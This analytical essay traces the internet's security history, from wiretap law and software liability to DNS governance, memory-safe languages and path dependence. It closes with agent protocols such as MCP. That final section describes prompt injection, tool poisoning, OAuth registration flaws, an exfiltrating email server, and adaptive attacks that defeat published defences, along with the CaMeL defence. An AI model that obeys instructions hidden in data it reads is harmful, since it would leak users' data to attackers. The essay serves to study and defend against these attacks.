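In July 2026 the GAO concluded that the cancellation was itself a rule, which the FCC should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. That opinion does not restore the January ruling. The FCC has meanwhile adopted narrower requirements. In June 2026 it ordered security improvements to the emergency alert system (National Law Review, *FCC Download*, 2026). It also required operators of undersea cable terminal equipment to have plans for managing cybersecurity risks (Mondaq, *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment On Additional Measures*).

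Congress may settle for voluntary rules. Warner and Senator Ted Cruz proposed that a group of officials and companies write best practices for carriers (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Their bill also provides for independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

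Unlike the export rules, CALEA still has a purpose, because police still want wiretaps. But it has become riskier to keep wiretap systems on networks that foreign intelligence services regularly attack. In 2022 a report commissioned by CISA described American telecoms as being in a "perilous and untenable situation", and according to CNA, the agency withheld it for four years. By December 2024 CISA was advising senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging apps. These protect the contents of messages even if an intruder controls the phone network, but they also prevent police from reading them, which is why the FBI opposed that kind of encryption in the 1990s.

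### Who pays for insecure software

Robert Morris, who released the 1988 worm, was the first person convicted by a jury under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He received three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. The companies that distributed the vulnerable mail and user-lookup programs faced no comparable penalty.

Prosecutors usually pursue the intruder if they can find him, while the software's maker points to a licence that disclaims responsibility for defects. In 1996 an American appeals court ruled that such licences could bind customers who saw the terms only after paying. Even without a disclaimer, the maker could often argue that a criminal caused the damage, and many courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

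Prosecuting attackers is a poor substitute for liability when they work for a foreign government, as the Salt Typhoon hackers allegedly do. The threat of prosecution can also discourage people from finding flaws, because testing someone else's system may be a crime. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge security researchers who act in good faith.

There is a reasonable case for not having held software makers liable for bugs. Nobody knows how to write large programs without them, and a volunteer who gives away code could not afford to cover the losses of every company that uses it. Strict liability in the 1980s might have prevented much of the free software that the internet runs on. The argument is much weaker for a large company that ships a device that has a factory-set password and cannot be updated.

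Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which people often blame instead, protects platforms from liability for what their users post and has little to do with insecure code. Digital Watch's *How early internet choices shaped today's AI* summarises an argument by Jovan Kurbalija that this 1996 provision, written to protect a young industry, still shields companies now worth trillions of dollars, and that AI companies benefit from the same thinking. The law is a good example of a rule outliving one of its original reasons.

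The European Union has now reversed the default for software in two laws:

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Sets security requirements for products with digital elements | Lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software |
| Main duties | No known exploitable flaws at sale, secure default settings, and security updates, normally for at least five years | Compensation without proof of negligence, which a contract cannot exclude |
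| In force since | December 10, 2024 | December 8, 2024 |
| Key dates | Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 11, 2026; most other duties apply from December 11, 2027 | Applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, the deadline for national laws |

The directive also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a hacker exploits a security defect to cause the damage. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but businesses cannot use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in. Both laws exempt free software developed outside commercial activity.

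It is too early to know whether either law improves security. Companies could sell the more secure European version of a product everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. In the 1990s, many manufacturers did not want to maintain two versions either, so export rules also weakened the products Americans bought. But security updates are easy to restrict by region, so companies may not provide them outside Europe.

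### Names, from a stapled list to ICANN

The ARPANET originally numbered its computers in the order engineers installed them, and each site kept its own list of names for the others. Malcic (2016), in *The problem of future users*, found a directory that Elizabeth Feinler, head of the Network Information Center in California, wrote by hand and stapled together in June 1973. The network needed one official list of names, and her center took charge of it because people already went there for information.

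A single list of computer names could not keep up with the internet's growth. In 1982 Clark advised designers to plan for perhaps 25,000 computers on about 1,000 networks, which was far too low. DNS solved the problem by dividing names into domains, which Jon Postel and Zaw-Sing Su defined as regions "of jurisdiction for name assignment". Each domain's operator could then add names without asking anyone else.

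Malcic argues that this design created the jobs that a governing body later inherited. For years Postel, who worked at the University of Southern California under government contracts, decided who ran .com and which other domain endings could exist. His authority came mostly from other engineers' respect for him. In January 1998 he asked the operators of the root servers to take their data from his computer instead of the government's official source, and most of those outside direct government control did. He called the change a test and reversed it after the White House objected.

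By then, domain names were worth a lot of money, and one man's reputation was no longer a sufficient basis for managing them. In September 1998, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, took over their management. The US Commerce Department kept the power to approve changes to the root. It had planned to give up its role by September 2000 but kept it until October 1, 2016, when its contract with ICANN expired. The department still has an agreement with Verisign, which runs .com.

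The dispute over control also affected security, because signing the root with DNSSEC required trusting someone with the key. The Commerce Department asked for public comments on this in October 2008, and the first signed root appeared 21 months later.

ICANN's supporters can point out that a domain name still leads to the same place almost everywhere. In 2022 ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disable Russia's .ru domain, saying it should not take sides. Critics say ICANN is too close to the companies that sell domain names. In 2019 it removed the price cap on .org, which many charities use, and within months a private equity firm offered more than $1.1 billion for the organisation that runs .org. ICANN blocked the sale in 2020, but only after a public outcry and a warning from California's attorney general.

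### How the IETF chooses its leaders

The IETF has no members and no seats reserved for governments. Anyone can join a working group, and the group's chair decides when there is "rough consensus", sometimes by asking people to hum and listening to how loud each side is.

Bucknall and colleagues describe an unusual way to choose leaders. Each year a random draw picks ten volunteers from people who qualify, for example by having attended three of the last five meetings. This committee fills the senior posts. If 20 qualified participants sign a petition, a similar committee forms and can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote. No employer may hold more than two of the ten seats, so a company can't take over the committee by sending hundreds of staff to meetings. By contrast, the two lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to tools, are appointed for life.

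A fair way of choosing leaders does not ensure equal influence over the standards. Companies can pay engineers to work on them full-time, while a charity may struggle to send anyone. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. This high share isn't strong evidence of corporate capture, since a few enthusiasts do much of the work in most volunteer organisations. Critics also say that a confrontational style of argument drives away non-profit groups even though participation is open, which may be the more serious complaint.

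The IETF has sometimes resisted powerful interests on security. In 2000 it decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards, partly because such requirements would make protocols more complicated and less secure. During work on TLS 1.3, representatives of American banks asked it to keep an old method of exchanging keys that let companies decrypt traffic recorded on their own networks. The working group refused, because the method would also have let anyone who later stole a server's key decrypt its past traffic.

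## Would earlier security have been possible, and better?

When the IETF refused the banks' request during work on TLS 1.3, its engineers already knew how to build something more secure. The internet's designers in the 1970s and 1980s had fewer options. One way to find out whether they passed up a better option is to ask why so few people use the systems whose makers took security more seriously.

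### OSI, Multics and SCION

Tony Rutkowski, an engineer and lawyer who worked on international telecoms standards, thinks the world picked the wrong network. In the 1980s, the NSA and its contractors developed the Secure Data Network System (SDNS), a set of security protocols for OSI, the formally planned rival to TCP/IP. In *The Untold History of the First Cyber Moonshot*, Michael Warner, the historian of US Cyber Command, asks whether SDNS would have been more secure, and Rutkowski calls this "a no-brainer". He says the government dropped OSI in the 1990s for political reasons, chiefly because Vice President Al Gore favoured TCP/IP.

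The dates don't fit his account well. In June 1992 the board that oversaw the internet's architecture met in Kobe and proposed replacing IPv4 with CLNP, OSI's equivalent. IETF engineers revolted at their own meeting the next month, and the board withdrew the plan. At that meeting Clark declared that the IETF rejected "kings, presidents and voting", a line Bucknall and colleagues quote. Gore took office six months later. A design based on CLNP stayed in contention until 1994, when the IETF chose the design that became IPv6.

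OSI was not secure from the start either. Its basic design dates from 1984, but the standards bodies did not publish a security architecture for it until 1989. Rutkowski also counts the government's ability to see who was on the network as part of security. He says that until 1994 the government knew every end point of the TCP/IP internet and what traffic went there, and that OSI had some of the same capabilities. These would have helped to trace attackers and anyone else the government wanted to watch.

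Some of OSI's security survived anyway. TLS certificates use X.509, a format from the OSI standards, and Rutkowski says IPsec came out of SDNS. Since engineers could move these parts to TCP/IP, OSI's failure probably delayed the internet's security more than it reduced it.

Multics was an operating system, not an alternative to TCP/IP, but the Morris worm got in through operating systems. MIT, General Electric and Bell Labs began work on Multics in 1965, and one of its goals was to protect users from one another. It ran programs in nested rings of privilege, so a faulty program in an outer ring could not alter the core of the system. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell reported to the US Air Force that they had broken into Multics and could have hidden a back door in it. They still judged it more secure than other systems of the time. In 2002 they noted that it had hardly suffered from buffer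 overflows, in which a program writes more data into a space in memory than the space can hold.

Only about 80 sites ran Multics, and its last owner stopped developing it in 1985. It needed an expensive mainframe with special hardware. After Bell Labs pulled out of the project in 1969, two of its programmers wrote Unix for a much smaller machine, and Bell Labs later licensed Unix to universities for very little. Security added to the cost of Multics, since some of the special hardware enforced its protection rings. But a university department that could only afford a small computer in 1975 could not have run Multics even without the security features.

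SCION is a newer design for routing between networks, which researchers began at Carnegie Mellon University in 2009 and continued at ETH Zurich. Under BGP, each network decides where to send a packet next, so a false announcement can divert it. Under SCION the sender chooses the path:

1. Networks tell each other about possible paths, and each network signs its own part.
2. The sender picks a path and writes it into the packet.
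3. Each network along the way checks a short code that it computed earlier with its own secret key. If someone has altered that step of the path, the check fails and the router drops the packet.

A hijacker who announces someone else's addresses gains nothing, because packets already in transit don't follow the announcement and senders can reject paths without valid signatures. Networks also form groups with their own root keys, which limits any foreign authority's power to take them offline.

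In 2021 the Swiss National Bank and SIX, the company that runs the country's interbank payments, launched a SCION network for banks. The banks all needed to reach one payment system, and its operators could tell them how to connect. An ordinary internet provider has much less reason to adopt SCION, because its customers can reach nearly everything they want without it. The Swiss network is good evidence that independent companies can run secure routing, but weak evidence about what BGP's designers could have built in 1989, when computers were thousands of times slower at cryptography.

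### Would encryption have driven users away?

Vint Cerf thinks users might have rejected an encrypted TCP/IP, although they did not reject any of these systems for being too secure. Most early users were college students, and he says in South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws* that they would not have been "disciplined" about looking after their keys and that many could have locked themselves out. He also admits that, after five years of working on the design, he did not want to stop and add cryptography.

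Cerf has not always taken this position. Cloudmark's *"Father of the Internet" wasn't thinking about attacks* describes a talk in which he said he would include public-key cryptography and 128-bit addresses if he could go back. He had assumed that the Defense Department would encrypt every link. The two statements are compatible if he wishes he had included encryption but doubts that people would have accepted it.

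Distributing keys was difficult. The US government approved DES in November 1976, so a public encryption method existed before TCP/IP was finished. But with DES, each pair of computers needs its own shared key. The 562 computers on the network in August 1983 would have needed 562 × 561 ÷ 2 = 157,641 keys.

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way around this in 1978. Each computer shares one permanent key with a central server, which issues a temporary key whenever two of them communicate, so 562 computers need only 562 permanent keys. MIT built a system called Kerberos on this idea, and by 1988 about 5,000 users, many of them students, were proving their identity to it just by typing a password.

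Cerf's worry about students seems too pessimistic for a single campus, because by the late 1980s a university could have used Kerberos to protect logins on its own network. The worry is more reasonable between campuses. Somebody would have had to run a central server that everyone else trusted, and there was still no obvious candidate to do so for the whole internet. Public-key methods remove the need for a shared server, but an American patent covered RSA from 1983 to 2000.

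Cerf also told the South China Morning Post that security "is retrofittable into the internet" and proved easier to add than address space. The histories of HTTPS and IPv6 support his view, since HTTPS, which added encryption to the web, has been adopted more widely than IPv6, which added address space.

### The cost of waiting

Hendrycks and Mazeika, by contrast, warn that adding safety late costs more and is sometimes infeasible. They cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, taken from a 1984 report for the Defense Department by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller. They describe the estimate as combining findings from multiple technologies, but the report's title, *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, suggests a narrower focus on aircraft.

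NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives a similar figure of 70 to 90%, and counts concept development, requirements and architectural design as the early stages. Both figures are shares of decisions, and do not measure how many accidents result from early decisions or how much it costs to correct one later. Engineers have to settle the number of engines on an aircraft before they can design the fuel pump, so we should expect most decisions that affect safety to come early.

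The figure also depends on what counts as one decision. TCP/IP's designers decided once to leave source addresses unchecked. The programmers of sendmail and finger later made thousands of small decisions, and the Morris worm exploited a few of them.

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, provided the classic evidence on cost. In the 1970s he collected figures from companies including TRW and IBM and found that, on large projects, fixing a requirements error after delivery could cost 100 times as much as fixing it at the start. On smaller projects the ratio was nearer 4 to 1.

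Tim Menzies and colleagues looked for the same effect in 171 software projects carried out between 2006 and 2014. They found that problems left unresolved for longer did not consistently take more time to resolve. All the teams used a disciplined method that required early reviews and careful time records, so the result may not apply to sloppier projects. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat Boehm's curve as a law of software.

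Neither study tells us much about the internet, because both measured the work a team does on its own project. Suppose that fixing a protocol takes one hour per computer and never gets harder. In 1983 the fix would have taken 562 hours for 562 computers, and one department could have ordered it. By October 1989 the internet had about 159,000 computers, so the fix would have taken about 159,000 hours, spread over many organisations that did not answer to each other. Waiting can therefore add a great deal of work even if Menzies and colleagues are right. But a fix that two or three browser makers can send to everyone may still take little work decades later.

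### What causes today's losses

Verizon, the American phone company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Its 2025 edition gives the most common ways in which attackers first got in, leaving out breaches that came from mistakes or insiders:

| Way in | Share of breaches | Could a better protocol have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login details | 22% | Only if the thief copied them from network traffic |
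| Flaws in software | 20% | Rarely |
| Deceptive messages | about 16% | Sometimes, if the sender's address was forged |

None of these categories consists mainly of protocol flaws. Deception in particular works well on a secure network. SC Magazine describes the Melissa virus of 1999, which arrived by email with the words "Here is the document you asked me for" and did more than $80 million of damage to American businesses. A year later, the ILOVEYOU virus infected more than 45 million computers. Both sent themselves to people in the victim's address book, so the message usually came from someone the recipient knew, and it would have been more convincing if the network had verified the sender.

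These figures understate the harm the protocols have done. Verizon counts only breaches, so floods of traffic that knock a website offline don't appear in the table. The network also helps attackers, whatever method they use to get in, because it lets them reach any computer in the world and makes them hard to trace.

More importantly, engineers have already fixed part of the original problem. In February 1994 CERT, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon, warned that intruders had collected login details for tens of thousands of systems by recording passwords as they crossed the network. The attack worked because the protocols sent passwords unencrypted. It is rare now because SSH and HTTPS encrypt them, so a study of breaches in 2025 measures the damage that remains after thirty years of repairs. The claim that early protocols cause insecurity was much closer to the truth in 1994.

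#### The 0.9 to 4.1% figure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes its estimate of consumer losses from a 2020 NIST page about national losses to cybercrime. The underlying study put losses in 2016 at $168 billion to $770 billion, mostly by scaling up a business survey from about 2005. So the estimate covers losses to businesses, from every kind of cybercrime.

Reported losses are far smaller. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, about 0.06% of GDP. Many victims never report, so the true figure must be higher. But about 40% of the reported losses came from investment fraud, in which victims typically send the money themselves.

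Business email fraud accounted for another 17%. The protocols are partly responsible, because email did not originally verify the sender, as Dan Lynch showed his colonel in the 1970s. But many of these criminals write from a hacked account or an address that closely resembles a real one, and the FBI's total does not separate the methods. Nobody seems to have produced a credible estimate of what the internet's protocols cost the economy each year.

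### An early choice that matters more

Software flaws account for a fifth of the breaches in Verizon's table, and many of those flaws stem from a different early choice, the use of the programming language C. Dennis Ritchie developed C at Bell Labs in the early 1970s, and programmers used it for Unix and later for much of the software that runs the internet. C does not check whether data fits into the space a program has reserved for it. The Morris worm exploited this in the finger program on Berkeley's version of Unix, which set aside 512 bytes for a request. The worm sent 536, and the extra bytes overwrote part of the program's memory in a way that made the program run the worm's commands.

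Languages that prevent this, called memory-safe languages, were available before C. In the 1960s Tony Hoare's team wrote a version of ALGOL that checked every access to a list of data. He later asked customers whether they wanted an option to turn the checks off to make programs faster. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often the checks caught mistakes.

C, however, was fast on small machines and easy to move to new ones. Memory-safe languages were practical for most business software by the late 1990s, but operating systems and browsers need speed and close control of memory. Programmers had no widely usable memory-safe language for them until Rust reached its first stable version in 2015. In 2019 Microsoft estimated that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors.

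Google's experience with Android suggests that this choice is easier to undo than it looks. Google did not rewrite the old code. It began writing most new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust, and left the rest largely alone:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors found in Android | 223 | fewer than 50 |
| Share of all Android vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |

By late 2025 the share had fallen below 20%. It fell so far because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code. Programmers keep finding and fixing flaws in old code, and Google calculated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If a program has 100 memory errors today and nobody adds more, about 14 to 29 would remain after five years.

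These are Google's own figures, and the company improved its testing tools over the same period, so the new languages may not be the only cause. Google also controls Android's code and can decide what language its programmers use. A volunteer who maintains a forty-year-old C library has fewer options. But developers can switch to Rust without waiting for anyone else, because a program in Rust can exchange data with a program in C. This avoids the coordination problem that held back IPv6.

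### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the philosopher David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem.

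Address space is a good example of the dilemma. Cerf told the South China Morning Post that asking for 128-bit addresses in the 1970s would have been "laughable" for an experiment. By the time the shortage was obvious, millions of machines used the shorter addresses.

Security fits it less well, because the warnings came early. Baran proposed encryption in 1964, Denning asked for sender identification in 1972, and Morris published his attack on TCP in 1985, when the internet had only about 2,000 computers. The network was still small by later standards when Bellovin published his list in 1989. For several years, people knew about serious flaws while the network was small enough to change. But no one had both the authority to make everyone change and a reason to do so. The military had moved its traffic elsewhere, and the universities had not yet suffered much.

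Somebody could have made routing more secure early on. From the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation's network, then the backbone of the American internet, accepted a route announcement only if it matched a central database of which network could announce which addresses. This was a crude form of the filtering that PCCW failed to do in 2008. The foundation closed the backbone in 1995 and handed its role to commercial carriers, but nobody required them to keep the filters.

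### Which omissions were avoidable?

The three degrees of path dependence that Liebowitz and Margolis proposed sort these omissions into harmless persistence (first), honest mistakes (second) and avoidable errors (third):

| Omission | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4 never required IPsec | First | IPsec runs on IPv4 anyway, and requiring it in IPv6 did not make people use it |
| No encryption in TCP/IP by 1983 | Second | Equipment was classified or expensive, and nobody had a practical way to share keys between organisations |
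| 32-bit addresses | Second | Few people expected the network to outgrow them |
| No signed routes in BGP | Second | Signatures were too slow and costly in 1989 |
| No filtering of customers' routes after 1995 | Third | The National Science Foundation's network had already done it |
| Unsigned DNS answers | Second | DNS dates from 1983, and a signing system that worked on a large scale took until 2005 |
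| Predictable DNS ports until 2008 | Third | Bernstein's software already used random ones |
| Predictable TCP numbers after 1985 | Third | Each manufacturer could have fixed its own products |
| No source-address filtering by default after 2000 | Third, for networks with one provider | The method was public, and equipment makers could have switched it on |
| Unencrypted web pages after 2000 | Probably third | Free, automatic certificates needed money and organisation more than new science |
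| Export-grade encryption | Third | Critics objected to it at the time |
| The Dual_EC random-number generator | Third | NIST had a public warning in 2007 and kept it until 2014 |
| Devices with factory-set passwords and no updates | Third | Manufacturers knew how to avoid both |
| Memory-unsafe languages | Second in the 1970s, increasingly third from the late 1990s | Safe alternatives became practical for one kind of program after another |
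| No sender identity in IP | Disputed | Easier tracing would have come at the cost of anonymity |
| Built-in wiretap access | Disputed | The public gains from police work and loses from spying |

Most of the second-degree entries are original designs, and most of the third-degree ones are failures to act after someone had published both the flaw and a remedy. The avoidable mistakes therefore mostly came later than the common story suggests. TCP/IP's designers had a decent excuse for leaving out encryption in 1978, but the manufacturers who left TCP sequence numbers predictable until 1994 had a much weaker one.

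Two of the third-degree entries depend on whose interests count. The US government wanted exported encryption to be weak. Until 1996 it classed encryption tools as munitions, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*. The weakness was an error only from the point of view of people who relied on the encryption. The same is true of Dual_EC if the NSA did build a back door into it.

Liebowitz and Margolis might also reject the entry on source-address filtering, because persuading the operators of tens of thousands of networks to install filters might well have cost more than it saved. But a safer default on new routers would have reached many of the same networks without anyone having to persuade their operators.

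## Protocols for AI agents: the closest parallel

Researchers are already reporting flaws in the protocols for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as produce text. The most widely used protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

MCP reduces the number of connectors that programmers have to write. If 10 AI applications each need to work with 100 tools, and every pair needs its own connector, programmers have to write 1,000. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

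### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a zookeeper asks the AI assistant on her laptop what the zoo's records contain about otters. The records are available through an MCP server, a small program that offers tools to AI applications. This one offers a tool called "search". The assistant's application contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with the server.

1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it needs.
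2. The application puts these descriptions into the AI model's input, together with the zookeeper's question.
3. The model produces a request to run "search" with the word "otters".
4. The client sends the request to the server in MCP's standard format.
5. The server runs the search and returns the records it finds.
6. The application adds the records to the model's input, and the model produces an answer or a request for another tool.

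The server can run on the zookeeper's laptop, where the application starts it like any other program. It can also run on a remote computer that the application reaches over the web, in which case it needs a way to block unauthorized users.

Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025, connects agents to each other. The zookeeper's agent could use it to ask a fish supplier's agent for a price, and the supplier's agent could then use MCP to look the price up in a database. Researchers have studied MCP much more closely, so most of the evidence for a comparison with the internet concerns MCP.

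### How fast MCP has grown

Bucknall and colleagues point out that MCP had over 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. The MCP count comes from Stein (2026). *How are AI agents used?* started with 73,338 candidates. After Stein removed duplicates, projects nobody had marked as a favourite, and entries without clearly defined tools, 19,388 servers remained, offering 177,436 tools.

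Connecting a computer to the internet in 1988 also took far more money and effort than publishing an MCP server does now. AI coding tools helped write 62% of the new servers in February 2026, by Stein's count. The comparison therefore exaggerates MCP's lead, but MCP is still growing very fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits that developers use to build on MCP, a fourfold increase during the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of developers must be far smaller.

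Agents are also increasingly using tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Stein estimated from downloads that these tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do more damage with them than with tools that only read data.

### Is MCP becoming hard to secure?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that security left out of MCP now will be expensive to add later. They expect the same obstacles that slowed IPv6 and DNSSEC, and add that people who already have an insecure version tend to compare the price of a secure one with what they pay now. MCP has network effects, because each new application gives developers more reason to write servers, and each new server makes MCP more useful to applications.

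#### Registering applications

MCP's first version did not require remote servers to check who was using them. In March 2025 its developers added OAuth, the web's usual way to let an application use someone's account on another service without learning the password. The user logs in to the service and approves the request. The service then sends a one-time code to the application's return address, and the application exchanges it for access to the account.

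Bucknall and colleagues describe this addition as optional, but *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as mandatory from the same date. The two accounts are compatible if a server could omit authorisation but had to use OAuth if it did check users' permission over the web.

OAuth is safe only if the authorization code goes to the right address. Normally, a developer registers an application and its return address with a service in advance. This is impractical when thousands of applications might connect to thousands of servers, so MCP let applications register themselves, a method called Dynamic Client Registration. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found registration flaws in 115 of them. Nearly all of these let anyone register any return address, so an attacker who tricked a user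 into approving a request could receive the code.

Bucknall and colleagues present this as a finding about servers that use authorisation, but it covers only some of them. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth. They kept only the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration, then removed duplicates and servers they could not test. Their figure therefore does not cover the more than half of OAuth servers that did not advertise automatic registration.

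Lock-in also explains little of the problem. A server's operator can restrict return addresses without waiting for MCP to change, although too strict a list will turn away some genuine applications. OAuth has a poor security record outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts and colleagues in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

About 41% of the live servers had no login, OAuth or otherwise, so anyone could use their tools. Most of those the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names and addresses. Its operator had intended it for internal use and forgotten to add a login.

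Many server developers lacked the expertise to handle automatic registration safely, so in November 2025 MCP adopted a different method as its first choice. The application's maker lists the permitted return addresses in a document at a web address it controls, and the server reads the list there. To stay compatible with older software, the new specification kept automatic registration as a fallback. An attacker can therefore still exploit a server that leaves the old method on, even if the victim's own application uses the new one.

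In July 2026, MCP's developers formally marked automatic registration for removal. It still works, and the project's new rules require them to wait at least twelve months before dropping it. Operators will then have to switch it off on their own servers, because removing it from the specification does not remove it from software already running. Even so, the developers took only eight months to start retiring it, whereas nobody has set an end date for IPv4.

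#### Starting local servers

An application starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that Anthropic's official software kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore run any command on the machine. OX estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable, and its researchers ran commands on six live services.

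OX wanted the kits to start only servers with a verified description, called a manifest, or only commands on an approved list. Anthropic refused. According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour expected and said developers were responsible for checking what went into the settings. Bucknall and colleagues explain that MCP's security model assumes the settings are trustworthy, so the application has to protect them.

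Anthropic has a point, because this setting is meant to start a program. It becomes dangerous when an application lets strangers write to it, for example through a web form. But OX found this mistake in many products, and a safer default in the kits might have protected many of their users.

OX's claim that one change would have protected everyone instantly is doubtful. Its own list of flaws includes a product with an approved list that attackers could bypass. Bucknall and colleagues say manifests would have broken every existing local server. Each server's author would have had to publish a manifest, and each application's maker would have had to enforce the check. OX also sells software that detects the problem, so it has a commercial interest in publicising it.

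This dispute is good evidence that changing MCP would take a lot of work, but weaker evidence that this is why it wasn't changed, since the reason Anthropic gave was about who should be responsible for security.

MCP also leaves much of that responsibility to users. Its specification requires that they "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", which few people can do. MCP's official registry, a public catalogue of servers, launched without scanning their code for malicious features. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. Approving each action would not have helped those users, because the emails they approved still went out as they intended.

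#### The redesign of July 2026

In July 2026 the project changed MCP in ways that broke existing software. Its announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month. So the project could still change the protocol despite its wide use.

Under the previous version, a client opened a session and received a session number that tied it to one running copy of the server. A company with ten copies had to keep sending that client's requests to the same one, or let all ten share their records of open sessions. The new version puts everything a server needs into each request, so any copy can answer. The official kits for four programming languages supported the new version from the first day, so developers could get much of the new code by updating a library, although those whose software relied on session numbers had more to rewrite.

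Developers had asked for this change because it makes large services easier to run. A security feature that costs them money and mainly protects other people would be a harder test, as the history of source-address filtering suggests. The July release did include some security improvements. For example, clients must now check which login service sent a reply, which prevents an attack that confuses one service with another. Releasing security improvements together with features that developers want is one of the remedies Ozment and Schechter suggested for slow adoption.

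The project does not plan to make breaking changes often. Its notes on the draft version, Model Context Protocol (2026), explain that the redesign "needed a clean break" and that developers who adopt it should be able to move to later versions without rewriting the same code. Developers need this kind of assurance before they commit to a protocol, but the assurance will also make it harder to introduce any security fix that needs another clean break.

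#### How strong is the parallel?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, and they call for studies to measure it. They do not claim to have shown that the deficit already exists. The evidence supports their argument, but they go too far when they advise readers to treat the difficulty of securing the internet as "a lower bound" on the difficulty of securing agent protocols.

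Two people have final authority over MCP's design, whereas nobody can order the tens of thousands of networks that use BGP to change it. A modest number of companies also account for much of MCP's use. In Stein's data, companies' official servers received 45 million of 78 million downloads, so if those companies adopted a safer version, it would cover a large share of users without waiting for every hobbyist. No MCP server was two years old when the redesign appeared, and programmers can rewrite a small program much faster than a phone company can replace its routers.

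A better reason for pessimism, which Bucknall and colleagues also raise, is that many weaknesses in AI agents have no known reliable fix to add, early or late.

### Instructions and data on one channel

In the American telephone network of the 1960s, the tones that controlled a call travelled on the same line as the speech. A tone of 2,600 hertz signalled that a long-distance line was free. A caller who played that tone into the phone could take over the line and call without paying, and John Draper became famous for doing it with a toy whistle from a cereal box. AT&T eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, where nothing a caller played could reach them.

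The security writer Bruce Schneier used this comparison in 2024 to explain **prompt injection**, in which an AI system wrongly follows instructions contained in the data it reads. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the tools' output as a single sequence of text. The application can label each part, but the model learns which parts to obey only through training, and nothing enforces the labels. If one of the zoo's records contained an instruction for AI assistants to email the staff list to a stranger, a model with an email tool might follow it.

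MCP would have worked correctly. Encryption, signatures and logins would all have succeeded, because the record came from the zoo's server, nobody altered it on the way, and the zookeeper had permission to read it. The same thing could happen without MCP if she pasted the record into the assistant herself. The weakness is therefore in the model, but MCP makes it more dangerous by supplying both the untrusted text and the tools for acting on it.

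In a related attack called tool poisoning, the hidden instruction is in a tool's description, which the model receives before anyone has used the tool. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers.

Bucknall and colleagues compare these attacks to phishing, which fools a person without breaking any protocol. They add that people's susceptibility to scams changes little over time, while companies update AI models every few months. One update could remove a weakness for millions of users or introduce a new one, so the risk is harder to predict than it was on the internet.

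#### Separating the two

Companies train their models to give the user's instructions priority over text from tools. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but some can still get through. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

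*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called CaMeL that came closer to AT&T's solution. Suppose the zookeeper asks her assistant to send the latest otter record to the vet named in it.

1. One model sees only her request. It writes a short program that finds the record, extracts the vet's address and sends the record there.
2. A second model reads the record and extracts the address. It cannot use any tools.
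3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of which values came from the record and applies security rules before each action. It might, for instance, ask the zookeeper to confirm an address that came from the record.

An instruction hidden in the record cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the record. The instruction could still make the second model return a false address, so the design also needs the rules in step 3.

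The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that includes handling email and making bank payments. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It also typically processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run because AI companies charge by the amount of text.

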